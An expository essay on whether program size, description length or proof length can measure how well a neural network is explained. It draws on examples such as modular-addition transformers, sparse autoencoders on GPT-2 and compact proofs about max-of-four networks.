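# Program size as a measure of how well a neural network is explained

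## What it means to measure an explanation by its size

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights, or parameters. A training procedure, not a person, sets them by making small adjustments until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Someone who has the weights can run the network, copy it and read every number in it, but may still have no idea how it arrives at its answers. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe this as a paradox in which researchers have complete formal knowledge of the system but little understanding of it.

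Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Much of the research replaces the network with something shorter: a formula, a circuit (a small set of the network's parts and the connections between them), a list of components, or a compressed copy. Whether the replacement's length can measure how well someone has explained the network depends on which length we use and what we want from an explanation, and researchers disagree about both.

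### Description length

The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to state it in a chosen code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates the link between description length and learning with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, and a good code shortens it to some fraction of its length. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so finding a shorter description means learning something about the data.

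The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this into a rule for choosing between hypotheses. Given data D, it selects the hypothesis H with the smallest total

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis. Suppose the data are n points on a graph and the hypotheses are curves. A straight line needs only two coefficients, so L(H) is small, but if the points bend away from the line, the reader needs a large correction for each of them. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through every point and leave nothing to correct, at the price of n coefficients, and it tends to fit the next batch of points badly. The sum is usually smallest somewhere in between.

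When a hypothesis assigns probabilities, the second term has a standard form, −log₂ P(D|H), so an outcome that the hypothesis gave a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode. The first term, the length of the hypothesis itself, has no standard form. Grünwald warns that the procedure risks becoming arbitrary, because the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and short under another.

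If H is a network, measuring its size requires a code for its weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, write each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign and a binary code for the numerator and the denominator, so that +2/5 takes 13 bits. They preferred this to adding up the magnitudes of the weights because a very small number can carry a lot of information in its digits. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, use a code that replaces a repeated run of bits with one copy and a count, so a network with an enormous number of weights can have a short description if the weights repeat. They prove that short programs in a simple language they define can be converted into such networks.

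Different settings of the weights can also compute the same function. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that yields it. A function can have a short description even when it is computed by a wasteful network whose own description is very long.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

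If the code is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program that prints a string and then halts is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. By the invariance theorem, the shortest programs for the same string in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant c, however long the string, because a program in one language will run in the other if an interpreter for it is added first. *Meaningful Information* accounts for the extra length in this way, as the description of the machine that interprets the program.

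Applying this idea to a network has two limits. First, no computer program can return the shortest program for every string, so in practice people can only find upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) points out that a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original, so their combined length is one such bound. Second, the length of the shortest program can differ by a constant from one programming language to another. This constant matters little for a very long string, but Grünwald notes that on small data the preferred hypothesis may depend on details of the language's syntax.

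### A worked example: addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. You add two numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. A lookup table can list all the answers. Each answer fits in 7 bits, so the table takes 89,383 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. Since a + b equals b + a, nearly half the entries are repeats. Dropping them leaves 6,441 entries, or 45,087 bits, plus a rule for finding the right entry.

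The text "(a+b)%113", in which the percent sign means "take the remainder after dividing by", exploits all the regularity at once. It has 9 characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits a character. It also needs an interpreter, whose size is the additive constant. A full interpreter for a language such as Python takes up megabytes, far more than the table, but one that handled only addition and remainders could be tiny. So with a modulus of 113, whether the text and its interpreter are together shorter than the table depends on the interpreter. With a modulus of 1,000,003, they are shorter with either interpreter, because the text grows to only 13 characters while the table grows to about 20 trillion bits.

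A trained network can do the same task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on 30% of the 12,769 questions. They then worked out from its weights how it answers the rest. The dimensions in the paper imply that the network has about 226,700 weights, which take up about 7.25 million bits at 32 bits each. That is about 80 times the size of a plain list of its answers.

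Its method is nothing like the one that schoolchildren learn. The network places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents that angle by its sine and cosine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the textbook identities allow:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

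sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the network combines these values into cos(w(a+b−c)), adds up the results over all its frequencies, and gives the highest total to the correct c. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take a = 100 and b = 50, for which the right answer is 37. With c = 37, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every circle has made a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. If the frequencies carry equal weight, the total is 5. With c = 38, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the total is −1.97. A single frequency would also give the right answer the highest total, but the runner-up would be very close, at 0.998 compared with 1. In the actual network, a weighted sum of this form accounts for 95% of the variance in the output scores.

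### Four quantities that people call size

The raw parameter count is the easiest size to state, but it is a poor guide to what a network has learned because training does not change it. DeMoss and colleagues point out in a summary of their paper that a network goes from guessing at random to answering correctly with no change in its number of parameters.

DeMoss and colleagues measure a network's size after compressing it. They round the weights to a coarser scale (quantisation), replace large weight matrices with products of thinner ones where that saves space, and compress the result with bzip2. They keep the smallest file for which the network's loss, the error score that training reduces, stays within a set tolerance of the original's. They applied this method to networks that learn arithmetic modulo 113. Such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later answer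 unseen questions correctly, a delay called grokking. The compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the networks began to generalise.

The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by naive compression. At the same ratio, the network would shrink from the 7.25 million bits above to roughly 180,000 to 240,000 bits, still at least twice the size of the table. This extrapolation is loose, because DeMoss and colleagues trained their networks with an extra penalty that makes them more compressible. The estimate is consistent with their finding that none of their networks became small enough for its size to guarantee anything about its errors on new questions.

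We can also measure how much of the program is active on one input. The lookup table uses a single 7-bit entry, while the text is used in full every time. The network uses about 212,500 weights, made up of three columns of its input matrix (one each for a, b and the equals sign) and nearly all the weights outside that matrix. The distinction between total size and active size matters most for replacements that consist of a large dictionary, which can take a lot of space to store but use only a few entries at a time.

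Finally, one can measure the execution trace, which is the record of every operation the program performs, or the length of a proof about what the program does. Running the network on all 12,769 questions proves how accurate it is, but takes about 1.7 billion multiplications in the MLP alone, the block of 512 simple units, or neurons, that forms the second half of the network. This brute-force proof gives the tightest possible bound on accuracy but is very long, as ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* observes. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) count a brute-force check as zero understanding of how the MLP works. They look for arguments whose length grows with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than with the product of the two, as brute force does. Explanation length is the length of an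 argument that shows why a network behaves as it does, while stored size is the number of bits, parameters or lines it takes to write a program down.

| | Lookup table | "(a+b)%113" | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 12,769 entries | 9 characters | about 226,700 weights |
| Bits as written | 89,383 | 72, plus an interpreter | about 7.25 million |
| Bits after compression | 45,087 or fewer | little to gain | perhaps 180,000 to 240,000 |
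| In use on one input | one entry | all of it | about 212,500 weights |
| Work on all inputs | 12,769 lookups | 12,769 additions and remainders | about 1.7 billion multiplications in the MLP |

### Three tests of understanding

One test of an explanation is how well it helps someone predict a network's output. The table and the text do equally well on this test, and both are perfect if the network answers every question correctly. If the network makes mistakes, the MDL sum includes the bits needed to describe them. *Grokking on modular addition*, 575-lab's independent rerun of the experiment, includes one network that ended at 99.84% accuracy on the questions held back from training, or about 14 wrong answers. Describing that network's behaviour with the text requires a list of exceptions. Each exception takes 14 bits to locate and 7 bits for the wrong answer, so the list takes about 300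 bits. The text and the list together still take fewer than 400 bits, plus the interpreter.

Another test of an explanation is whether it predicts the effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the network's inner state or weights. The most common kind is ablation, in which the researcher removes a part, for instance by setting a neuron's value to zero. The resulting change in output is called the causal response. The text "(a+b)%113" gives no way to predict this response because nothing in it corresponds to a neuron or a weight matrix. The sine-and-cosine account predicts that removing a frequency the network uses should do damage and removing any other should not, which is what Nanda and colleagues observed.

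The difference between these two tests underlies two senses of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate values that the explanation implies at each layer to closely match the network's own. The rerun by 575-lab shows how much the two can differ. Of two training runs with the same settings, random seed and data, one ended with frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44 and the other with those four plus 6, apparently because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The 72-bit text fits both networks almost equally well, although removing frequency 6 should matter in only one of them. This result comes from a single unreviewed model card, but it agrees with other findings. According to *Uncovering a Universal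 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers found that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

The remaining test is whether an explanation contains concepts that people can name. A named concept is a category that people already have a word or phrase for, such as "starts with S", and can check against labelled examples. In modular addition, an obvious candidate is "the sum has passed 113", since a person doing the task by hand would check for it. The sine-and-cosine method has no such step, because a cosine repeats after a full turn. It instead uses "the cosine at frequency 35", which is a precise quantity, but one that nobody had a use for before examining the network.

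### Which of the three explains the network?

The text is by far the shortest, and it predicts the outputs. But it states the task the researchers set, so they could have written it before they trained anything. The same is true of the table, which is longer. The weights match the network in every respect because they are the network, but no one could read them until someone worked out what they do.

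The sine-and-cosine account seems the best candidate because it takes only a few lines to write and matches much of what happens inside the network, but researchers disagree about whether it is complete. Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) repeats that verdict. Yip and colleagues object that the account covers the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the MLP turns one into the other. The length of such an account also depends on the language it is written in. For example, *The Discrete-Log Clock* deals with networks that multiply, which seem to use every frequency when analysed with the mathematics suited to addition, but only a few with the mathematics suited to multiplication.

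Some researchers hold that when two descriptions both fit a network, the shorter one is the better explanation, because whoever found it has found a real regularity. Others hold that the argument showing why the network behaves as it does should be short, no matter how many bits the program takes to store. A third group holds that no measure of length captures what the parts of a network mean.

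## The case for treating a shorter description as a better explanation

The philosophical argument for this view is about people. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, holds that to understand something is to have compressed information about it in a form the mind can use. In one of his examples, a student who has crammed for a logic exam can recite a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws, which relate "and", "or" and "not". The teacher has never memorised the derivation but can rebuild it fairly easily from some remembered facts and rules. Wilkenfeld also recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof for speed and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

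Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more information about it, of a kind useful in the context, from an accurate representation with a shorter description length. He measures the length with the two-part MDL sum. A commentator suggested that "useful knowledge" would serve just as well without compression. Wilkenfeld replied that understanding has to carry over to new cases, so it matters how much new information a person can generate relative to how much they have stored, and that ratio is a measure of compression.

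Someone who has memorised all 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113 would have to relearn much of the table if the modulus changed to 127, while someone who knows the rule "(a+b)%113" would only have to change one number.

Wilkenfeld thinks the larger benefit of compression is that it guards against overfitting, or treating accidents in the data as part of the pattern. He gives the example of 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A polynomial of degree ten fits them more closely, and it may take fewer bits than the quadratic plus a list of 22 exact errors. In that case, by his definition, the degree-ten polynomial gives the better understanding of those 22 points. He accepts this but adds that the quadratic is better for understanding how the points fit into the wider world, because it predicts future data more accurately. Whether the shorter description is the better explanation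 therefore depends on what we want to explain. This matters for neural networks because someone studying the task can treat a network's mistakes as noise, while someone studying the network itself has to explain them.

### The .zip file objection

One objection to treating a shorter description as a better explanation is that a computer can compress a book into a .zip file without understanding it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses this objection along with a similar case from astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but nobody would have learned anything about the planets from that.

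Queloz and Beckmann reply that even the .zip program is sensitive to some structure. It finds repeated strings and common symbols, so in a modest sense it predicts what comes next. They cite work by Delétang and colleagues, who used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data. The output was noisy because the compressor had picked up only shallow patterns. The stenographer also exploits a real pattern, but one in Brahe's notation. That pattern may help shorten other texts in the same notation, but it will never predict the position of Venus. Queloz and Beckmann call compression "promiscuous" because very different structures can be used to compress the same data. So they would ask of any compression which structure makes it possible.

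Queloz and Beckmann therefore do not follow Wilkenfeld in equating understanding with compression. On their account, a person who understands a subject has a mental model of how its parts relate. The model makes the subject more predictable, and whatever is predictable does not have to be stored separately. Compression is a consequence of understanding, or in their phrase its "representational shadow".

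Wilkenfeld answers this kind of case differently. He agrees that not every compression improves understanding. Someone who spots a run of similar symbols in a proof, learns a quick rule for that run and memorises the rest understands the proof no better. But he thinks people rarely compress information this way, because they would not find it useful. The limits of human memory and attention filter out most compressions that do not help. This defence is weaker when a computer does the compressing. DeMoss and colleagues compressed their networks using steps that do not depend on whether a person could use the result. Some of the reduction in file size may come from the network's method and some from the way the weights are written down, and the file size does not show how much comes from each.

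Logic is a harder case. A single connective, the Sheffer stroke, can replace all the usual ones ("and", "or", "not", "if" and so on). It is written A↑B and means "not both A and B". Using it alone makes the system's vocabulary as small as possible, but makes the system much harder to use. "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and Queloz and Beckmann's version of "A if and only if B" has 11 strokes. They argue that the two-part sum correctly rates this system as worse for everyday reasoning, because it reduces L(H) slightly but increases L(D|H) a lot. However, someone who wants to know how the connectives relate to each other does learn something from the fact that one is enough.

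Queloz and Beckmann also allow the two parts of the sum to have different weights. They minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), where M is the model and λ sets how much its simplicity matters. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary MDL. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law might set it high, and an ethnographer studying a particular culture might set it low. They argue that people prefer simple models partly because they have to demonstrate their understanding to others and teach it. A system trained only to predict well doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to end up with what they call opaque understanding, in which accurate predictions come from a model too complicated to communicate. If they are right, a network's own weights will rarely be the short description people want, and someone will have to look for a shorter one.

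### Sparse autoencoders as a way of sending a message

Much of that search concerns the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, each layer produces 768 activations for every token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents these activations with a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed pattern of 768 numbers. The SAE's encoder computes which latents are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their patterns to approximate the original activations.

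Researchers usually train SAEs to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active latents as possible. They use this sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability, because asking people to judge thousands of latents is slow and expensive. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length as a better stand-in. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, with some tolerance for error. You send the decoder once, and then, for each token, a list of the active latents and their strengths. The decoder's size is fixed, while the total size of the lists grows with the number of tokens, so for a large dataset they count only the lists.

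The length of the message for one token is then at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits for each latent's strength, and D is the number of latents in the dictionary. The term log₂ D is the cost of saying which latent is meant. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a publicly available SAE for GPT-2 and compare it with two extremes. One is to send the 768 activations directly. The other is to give every possible activation its own dictionary entry, which takes one entry for each possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

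| What the sender transmits | Active entries per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of the SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The activations themselves | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible activation | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last row, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them. The SAE still has the shortest message, though by a much smaller margin.

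The comparison with the raw activations also favours the SAE, as they acknowledge, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two methods lose nothing. This may account for most of the difference. By a standard result in information theory, an ideal code that lost 7% of the variance would need at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits, for each of the 768 activations. The total is about 1,470 bits, close to the SAE's. The SAE's figure is an upper bound, so the SAE might still need fewer bits, but these numbers do not show that its latents capture a regularity that a dense code would miss.

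### Why sparsity alone goes too far

A larger dictionary usually lets an SAE reach the same accuracy with fewer active latents. If sparsity is the only goal, enlarging the dictionary is always worthwhile until each activation has its own entry and L₀ is 1, which makes the SAE a lookup table. Description length also counts the bits needed to identify each active latent, and a larger dictionary requires more of them. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 latents adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the description only if the number of active latents falls from 65 to 62 or fewer.

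However, the 1,405-bit description is short because it leaves out the decoder. Suppose we record a billion activations and give each one its own entry. Naming an entry takes only 30 bits instead of 1,405, but the decoder now has a billion entries of 768 numbers each. At 7 bits a number, that is 5,376 bits per entry, so nothing has been compressed. The decoder's size is negligible only if it stays fixed while the dataset grows. For the 25,000-latent SAE, this is a reasonable assumption. Its decoder takes about 134 million bits at the same precision, and the shorter messages save that many bits after about 34,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues also guard against memorisation by measuring the SAE's error on data it was not trained on.

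They tested their method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, and compared those that reached the same mean squared error, about 0.0150, on test images. Rounding each active value to roughly 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001. SAEs with small dictionaries and many active latents had latents that were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns, and the message was long because it contained many values. SAEs with large dictionaries and few active latents had many latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the message was long because identifying each latent took more bits. The shortest message came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

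This is the most intuitive result in favour of the view, since a person might describe handwriting in terms of strokes. It is limited evidence, though, because the SAEs were compressing pictures rather than the activations of a network that processes pictures. The researchers also judged strokes to be more meaningful than fragments or whole digits by inspecting a sample of latents themselves, and did not ask other people to rate the latents.

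Sparsity and description length can also favour different sets of latents for an SAE. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs and occur independently, so both are present in 1%. An SAE could have one latent for A and one for B. Or it could have three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", with at most one active at a time. The three-latent version is sparser, with an average of 0.19 active latents instead of 0.20. But its description is longer, at 0.954 bits per input instead of 0.938, if each latent has its own optimal code. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three-latent version is both sparser and shorter, at 0.685 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this model to explain feature splitting, in which larger SAEs replace one latent with several more specific ones. In this model, splitting always increases sparsity, but it shortens the description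 only when A and B occur together often enough.

Description length also gives a reason to keep a general concept that sparsity gives a reason to break up. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and half of those animals are birds. An ordinary SAE can use separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird". The "animal" latent then stays off for birds, much as in feature absorption, where a general latent fails on cases that a more specific one covers. A hierarchical scheme instead sends "animal" first and then, only if it is active, whether the animal is a bird. This takes 0.92 bits per input instead of 0.94, although more latents are active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical message is never longer, whatever the percentages.

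### Why Ayonrinde and colleagues need a second requirement

Besides a short message, Ayonrinde and colleagues require what they call independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active latents together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each. If the meaning of each latent depended on which others were active, nobody could learn what they all meant, because 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because it adds up the patterns of the active latents. A hierarchy like the one for animals and birds meets it too, since a person can understand each branch separately. A decoder that combines latents in arbitrary nonlinear ways does not meet it, even if it makes the message shorter.

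This requirement comes from the limits of human working memory, not from MDL. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore prefer the shortest description among those that people can break into parts, and they have to decide in advance what counts as breaking a description into parts. Even when a description meets the requirement, the effect of one latent on the output can still depend on the others, because the latents' contributions to the activations add up but the later layers of the network are nonlinear.

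Ayonrinde and colleagues say that their work covers only the mathematical description of a network, which splits it into working parts. The semantic description, which gives the meaning of each part, is a separate step. Their bit count therefore excludes the effort of working out that a latent represents, say, a pen stroke.

### Adding the cost of interpretation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), a purely theoretical workshop paper, includes that effort in the total. It represents a network as a diagram of boxes connected by wires. Each box computes something, and the wires carry the results. An interpretation explains each box in human terms, and these explanations must fit together into an account that agrees with the network's behaviour. Each explanation must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what its box does,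 within a set tolerance. This rules out empty explanations such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every box.

Gauderis and colleagues also apply MDL differently from ordinary statistics, where the data contain noise and the sum L(H) + L(D|H) balances simplicity against fit. A network's weights are known exactly, so there is no noise to allow for. The researchers therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it.

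The length of an explanation in human terms depends on the reader, so it is hard to measure directly. Gauderis and colleagues replace it with a quantity they call compositional description length:

L(M, I) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M, I)

Here M is the network as drawn in the diagram and I is the interpretation. Representation complexity, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and every component. Interpretation complexity, L_int, is the number of bits needed to translate what the components do into concepts the reader has. For the network that adds modulo 113, the sines and cosines would count toward L_rep. L_int would include the explanation that a sine and cosine pair marks a position on a circle, which is longer for a reader who doesn't know trigonometry.

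They prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. Someone who has the components and the wiring can work out what the whole network computes, and if they also have the translation rule, they can produce the explanation. Describing the explanation therefore takes at most as many bits as describing all three, plus a constant for the instructions on how to combine them.

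But lowering an upper bound does not necessarily lower the thing it bounds. In this framework, the explanation of the whole network depends only on what the network computes and on the translation rule. If researchers keep the rule and redraw the network as a different set of components that computes exactly the same thing, the explanation of the whole and its minimum length stay the same. Only the derivation of that explanation from the parts can become shorter. A shorter derivation may be what a person trying to follow the network cares about, but it is a weaker result than a guarantee that compression makes the explanation more concise.

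### The parsimony criterion

Gauderis and colleagues illustrate representation complexity with a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire. As a single block, the classifier has 256 weights and a complexity of 2,096 bits. A second version sends some of the inputs through a shared component that feeds both the animal part and the colour part. It has 208 weights and a complexity of 1,824 bits. In a third version, the colour part no longer receives anything from the shared component, which removes eight weights and a wire and reduces the total to 1,744 bits.

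The move from the first version to the second shows a trade-off within representation complexity. The wiring grows from 48 bits to 160, but the components shrink by 384 bits. Taken too far, splitting a network into simpler parts would produce a diagram too large for anyone to follow. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function can be broken down into a polynomial number of parts, each of which depends on only a few variables. This is some reassurance, but a polynomial number can still be far more than a person can read, and the theorem does not guarantee that the parts will mean anything to anyone.

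Their parsimony criterion says when a more compact version M′ improves on the original M:

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

The bits saved in describing the network must at least equal the bits added in interpreting it. The third version of the classifier saves 80 bits compared with the second, so it is an improvement unless its parts take more than 80 extra bits to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues judge that they take no extra bits, because the colour part can now be understood without reference to the animal part. This seems right, but they did not measure it.

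The criterion rearranges the statement that the new total is no larger than the old one, so it would hold for any two quantities added together. It is useful because it makes clear that compression can increase the total. For example, a more compact network might replace linear components that matched human concepts well with nonlinear ones. Applying the criterion requires a way to measure interpretation complexity in bits, which Gauderis and colleagues do not provide.

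### When does compression guarantee a better explanation?

Gauderis and colleagues avoid measuring interpretation complexity by assuming that the code is comonotonic, meaning that a network with a shorter description is always at least as easy to interpret. Compression can then never increase interpretation complexity. The left side of the parsimony criterion is therefore zero or more and the right side is zero or less, so every compression satisfies the criterion.

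The proof is valid, but it assumes that the code already ranks networks in the same order as human interpreters would. The conclusion that a shorter description is easier to interpret follows almost directly from this assumption. The proof does not show that any particular code has this property, and Gauderis and colleagues say that the code in their own classifier example lacks it.

In other codes in use, a shorter description is not obviously a better explanation either. Ayonrinde and colleagues had to add a requirement, independent additivity, because a shorter message can be harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest building sparsity into the code, but sparsity depends on how one describes the network. A code that rewards sparsity would rank the multiplying networks in *The Discrete-Log Clock* differently depending on whether its designer used the mathematics suited to addition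 or to multiplication.

A weaker assumption might be enough in practice. Gauderis and colleagues say that the more closely a code reflects the real difficulty of interpretation, the more reliably compression will help. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking people to interpret pairs of networks and checking how often they find the one with the shorter description easier. If a code passed this test on enough pairs, researchers would have some reason to expect a computer search for short descriptions to produce readable ones. But the theorem does not establish how much disagreement between the code and the interpreters is acceptable, or how often a search would lead to cases where they disagree.

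The reason to expect a shorter description to be a better explanation is a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which Gauderis and colleagues take from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It concerns systems with implicit explanatory knowledge, which are systems that have learned regularities that could serve as explanations. Under the conjecture, people can understand most of such a system's important behaviour if that knowledge falls within some class of complexity. The intuition is that a network and a person who solve the same problem will often rely on the same regularities, so removing everything redundant from the network should leave something a person can recognise.

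The modular addition network supports the conjecture but not the intuition behind it. People have worked out much of how the network adds, but its method isn't the one a person would use by hand. The conjecture is also vague about which behaviour is important and how large the class of complexity is. It could be true of small networks that do arithmetic but false of large language models.

Gauderis and colleagues point out that none of their formal results assume the conjecture. They add that if it is false for some network, this can be discovered with a comonotonic code, because nobody will find a shorter version of the network under that code. But this only works if the code is comonotonic. Someone who chooses a code because they wrongly believe that sparse networks are easier to understand can keep finding shorter descriptions that are no easier to read, and they can't detect the mistake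 from the number of bits.

A short description can also be hard to understand. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. A program of a few lines can take a very long time to run, and the standard measures do not count the work of finding out what it does.

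## The case for measuring the length of the reasoning instead of the stored program

Some researchers think stored size is the wrong length to measure, because a short program can take a long time to work out. One exchange about this began when Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, called worries about the trade-off between an explanation's precision and its length premature. He wrote that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, much as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar would need the idea of a combustion engine, which a list of every plate and cable in the car would not supply.

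A researcher who had worked on proofs about neural networks replied that program size was the wrong length to measure. In the researcher's view, the longest and least insightful explanation of a network is not its list of weights but the record of every operation it performs on every item of its training data, and understanding the network means shortening that record. The researcher added that a scholar who already knew that sparks jump between pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands could follow a frame-by-frame account of the car. He would come to accept that it can move, and his only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole account in his head. For neural networks, the basic facts are addition and multiplication, which everyone already knows.

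Jason Gross, who led the work on those proofs, makes the same distinction in Filan's March 2025 interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. He points out that a replacement can be larger than the network and still shorten the record. Suppose a network has a million weights and uses all of them on every input. Its replacement has ten million weights but uses only 50,000 on any one input. The replacement takes ten times as much space to store, but the record of what it does is 20 times shorter.

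### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*, suggests defining an explanation of how a network behaves on a dataset as a formal proof, so that the explanation's length is the length of the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers. Each of their proofs combines a calculation with a general argument. The calculation uses a network's weights to produce a lower bound on its accuracy, and the argument shows that the bound is valid whatever the weights are. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, because the argument is short compared with the weights.

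Proving that a network is at least 0% accurate takes no calculation, and a brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, gives its exact accuracy. Someone who knows nothing about the network can also stop partway, because if it has been right on half of all possible inputs, its accuracy is at least 50%. Each extra percentage point takes the same number of operations. Gross and colleagues use this relation between calculation and guaranteed accuracy as the baseline for zero understanding, so an explanation has value if it guarantees a higher accuracy with the same amount of calculation.

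The length of a proof measures only the work of checking it. Gross tells Filan that it excludes the time researchers spend studying the network and the difficulty of finding a complicated string that the proof uses. A short proof could therefore rely on numbers that came from a huge computer search and that nobody can interpret. Gross sees this as an advantage for automated research. If an AI system claims to have explained a network, people can grade the claim by the length of its proof and the strength of the guarantee, and it would be hard for the system to cheat.

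### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has no MLP and a single attention head, which moves information between positions in the input. The reported dimensions imply 8,320 weights per network, or about 266,000 bits at 32 bits per weight. On average, the networks give the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million).

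At the last position, the attention head divides its attention among the four numbers, and a number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. The network then copies whatever it is attending to. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 31, then 50 gets more than ten billion times as much attention as 31, so the network outputs 50. If the two largest numbers were 50 and 49, the ratio would be only about 3.4 to 1.

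A proof can use this method to avoid running every input. For 12, 50, 7, 31, it only has to check the inputs that end in 31, have 50 as their largest number and contain at most one other value, either 12 or 7. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network of this type handles all of these correctly, it also handles the original input correctly, so the calculation only has to cover combinations of three numbers. Gross says the proof requires only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as error.

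Proofs that go through only pairs of numbers use more of the explanation, including the fact that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on its position. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in total. These are four of them, with averages over the 151 networks:

| What the proof goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
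| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with the cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 31.6% |

Guaranteeing 95.3% without any understanding of the network would take about 134 trillion operations, so the proof in the second row is about four million times shorter. The advantage grows with the length of the input. There are about 10³⁶ possible sequences of 20 numbers, but by the formula in the paper, the same kind of proof would need only about 25 times as many operations as it does for a sequence of four. The network has 8,320 weights in every row of the table, so its stored size does not reflect these differences.

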